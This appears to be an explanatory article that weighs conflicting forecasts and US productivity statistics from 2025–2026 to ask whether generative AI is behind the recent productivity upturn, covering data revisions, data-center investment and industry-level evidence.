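The size of the saving makes the most difference, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Multiplying an 80% saving by Acemoglu's other inputs gives 2%. The higher forecast leaves out labor's share because Tamkin and McCrory estimated labor productivity. According to the Canadian bank BMO, their figures amount to 1.8 points a year for labor productivity and 1.1 for total factor productivity. The 1.1 is the fair comparison with Acemoglu's 0.07, and it is still about 16 times as large.

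METR objected that people may not get the same speedup on a whole category of work as on the queries they bring to Claude. For example, the official list of occupational tasks that Tamkin and McCrory used groups memos with invoices, letters and financial statements. If the fivefold speedup applies to only a quarter of the time people spend on such groups, the forecast national gain falls from 17.7% to 4.4%.

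The 80% also relies on an AI model's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR found that such guesses ran higher than its staff's. On the other hand, the forecast covers only one company's chatbot and leaves out tasks that Claude couldn't yet do. In early 2026, Anthropic lowered its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year. BMO puts most private-sector forecasts at 0.1 to 0.3 points.

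Relatively small differences in each input can combine to produce a large difference in the forecast. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and got 6.8% over ten years. Each of their inputs is at most about three times his, but their forecast is ten times as large. McCrory, Anton Korinek and three other economists used a range of scenarios instead of a single set of inputs. Their 2026 scenarios give gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years.

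Trials can improve the estimate of how much AI saves on a task, but they provide hardly any information about how much of the economy will use AI, which the forecasters also disagree about.

### What the US figures show

Output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, the rate was 0.3%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected 2.8% for the nonfarm business sector.

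An annual rate is what a quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year, so output per hour rose by about 0.9% in those three months. This way of reporting also magnifies errors. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, as Newsroom America reported, and by November the bureau had raised the figure to 2.1%. The revision changed the estimated level of output per hour by less than 0.2%, but it was enough to turn no improvement over the decade's average into a clear one.

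Earlier quarters were just as erratic. In the January edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9%, although productivity had risen only 1.9% over the year. The bureau first put fourth-quarter growth at 2.8%. By May the figure was 1.8%, according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026).

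Growth over a whole year is more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a 2.1% rise over the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the forecast gains from AI arrived evenly over ten years on top of the earlier 1.4%, annual growth would be about 3.2% under Tamkin and McCrory's forecast and about 1.5% under Acemoglu's. The actual figure lies between the two but doesn't refute either, because AI may spread slowly at first and other things can raise productivity.

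Total factor productivity looks weaker. It rose by 0.8% in 2025, and its growth slowed in each of the last two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The Bureau's industry figures, published on November 20, 2026, show increases in only seven of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service.

### Is AI behind the upturn?

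Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case for AI's influence in the *Financial Times* in February 2026. New data had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters still put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. Producing as much with fewer workers than previously estimated meant that output per worker was higher. Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the decade's average. Fortune (2026) quotes his conclusion that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve. *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) also quotes the article.

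The jobs revision explains only a little of this growth. The United States has about 159 million payroll jobs, so removing 403,000 of them raises output per worker by about 0.25%. Later official data were less favorable, showing productivity growth of 2.2% for 2025 as a whole, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*.

The employment data may also undercount workers. *Q1 2026*, an analysis that finds a revival in US productivity growth, points out that the Bureau corrects its job counts with unemployment insurance records, which leave out unauthorized immigrants. If those immigrants are still working, the corrected count is too low and measured productivity is too high. The analysis still puts trend productivity growth at 2.5%, up from less than 2% between 2009 and 2019.

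Carl Benedikt Frey prefers a measure from the San Francisco Fed that adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per waiter, which raises ordinary labor productivity without any new technology. On the adjusted measure, productivity grew by just 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. That figure is also uncertain, because the adjustment relies on estimates of effort, which nobody observes directly.

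A slow labor market could also explain the productivity growth. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026) that weak hiring and slow labor force growth were holding down total hours while output stayed strong. AI could be one reason companies hire less, but productivity would rise in the same way if they were short of applicants or nervous about the future.

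The most direct challenge to the AI explanation for the recent pickup in productivity concerns timing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say they think the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and conclude that its effects on aggregate productivity have been small so far. However, they consider large and lasting effects likely.

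The upturn's early start is good evidence that AI didn't trigger it, but AI could still be prolonging it. For example, some change during the pandemic could have raised productivity growth by one percentage point until 2023 and then faded, just as AI began to add one point. The national figures would then show steady growth and no sign of AI. To rule this out, economists would have to know how fast productivity would have grown without AI, and they can't learn that from one national series.

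Data on AI use give a rough range for how much it could have raised output. Generative AI was involved in 4.1% of US work hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If AI lets people produce 1.5 times as much in those hours, the increase in use would have added about 0.8% to output. At 1.1 times, it would have added less than 0.2%. The larger figure could account for the whole rise in productivity growth above its old average, while the smaller one would be too small to distinguish from revisions to the data. Whether AI explains the rise therefore depends on how much it increases the value of work done with it, which studies of individual workers have not settled.

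Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, takes a middle position. He estimated in an interview for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) that AI had added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth in total since 2019. Labor productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year in that period, or roughly 14% in total, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the growth. He expects annual growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, partly because perhaps only a tenth of companies have worked out how to use AI well. The economist Ilian Mihov told the same reporter that total factor productivity was falling in 2026 and that there had been no AI miracle.

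Economists may not be able to recognize a period of high productivity growth while it is happening. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) find no strong evidence of one in two standard measures. But the mixed signals resemble those of the early 1990s, before the computer boom. The San Francisco Fed points out that economists recognized that boom only once it was well under way.

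### Building data centers and using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it productively, because companies spend money on data centers. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimate this boost by adding up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade, because much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 billion on a data center, including $70 billion on imported chips, US GDP rises by only $30 billion.

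Soto and colleagues find that these categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the net effect varied a lot and imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters. The categories also include ordinary office software and computers. Hazan reports that Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment to US growth in 2025 at "basically zero". These views are closer than they sound, because heavy spending can add little to growth once imports are subtracted.

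Building data centers raises GDP, but it also adds hours of work, so it doesn't necessarily raise output per hour. A finished data center can raise output per hour later by giving workers more equipment, as the excavator did for Bob's trench diggers. Total factor productivity excludes the effect of added equipment, so it is the better statistic for finding gains from using AI. In 2025 labor productivity grew by 2.2% and total factor productivity by 0.8%. The other 1.4 points or so came from more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce, and data centers were only part of that capital.

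Even total factor productivity doesn't separate the two effects perfectly. A half-empty data center counts as capital but produces little, which lowers the figure. A law firm that rents AI by subscription uses computing power that belongs to another industry. Soto and colleagues also warn that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the estimate.

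The information sector shows how hard it is to separate the gains from using AI from other sources of growth. Its output per worker grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). But the sector had already averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so only about six percentage points are unusual. If the sector produces 5% of US output, those six points add 0.3 points to national growth. The sector also includes data processing and data centers, so some of the increase may come from selling computing power to AI companies rather than from publishers and broadcasters using AI to work better.

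### What would identify AI's part

If AI is raising productivity, growth should speed up most in the industries that use it most, and only after they start using it. Since those industries may always have grown quickly, the gap between heavy and light users has to widen, as in this invented example:

| Productivity growth per year | Heavy users of AI | Light users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 points |
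| Afterwards, if AI caused the upturn | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.5 points |
| Afterwards, if something else lifted every industry | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.5 points |

A convincing study would also separate companies that use AI from those that make it, and would find that the gap grew as companies used AI more. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so there is no clear break in the gap.

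In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Kansas City Fed researchers Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) combined quarterly productivity data for each industry with a Census Bureau survey of how many companies use AI. They measured each industry's contribution to national productivity growth as its own productivity growth times its share of the economy's output, so an industry that makes up 4% of the economy and raises its productivity by 10% contributes 0.4 points. Industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth, but AI use explained little of the change in what industries contributed to national growth. A few industries produced most of the pickup since late 2022. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reported that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy but gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

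The closest match to the expected pattern comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, studied 61 private industries. They counted an industry as AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for the share of companies using AI in 2022.

| Average yearly growth in total factor productivity | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
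|---|---|---|---|
| 11 AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 points |
| 50 other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 points |

The gap widened by 2.1 points a year, far more than chance would easily produce. But about two fifths of the widening came from the other industries doing worse, and AI is unlikely to have caused a decline in farming or construction.

The dates don't fit generative AI well either. Almost half of the later period came before ChatGPT. Only 5.2% of companies used any kind of AI in 2022, and a sector could be in the top quarter for AI use with little more than 7% of its companies using it. Suppose 10% of the companies in an industry used AI and all companies were the same size. The users would have had to become about 20% more productive every year to raise the industry's growth by two points. Large companies use AI more, so the necessary gain would be smaller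 in practice, but it still seems too big for the AI of 2022 and 2023.

The result also depends on how Highfill and Samuels chose the AI-intensive industries. When they used survey answers from 2018 instead of 2022, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The 2018 list of sectors differs only in having finance and insurance instead of education. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary, and they didn't try to separate AI producers from AI users.

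So no study has found the whole pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' industry figures for 2025 don't match it either, because Soto and colleagues class wholesale trade, the leading industry, as only moderately exposed to AI. But those figures mostly cover the months before coding agents came into wide use. If the Bureau keeps the same schedule, it will publish the 2026 figures in late 2027.
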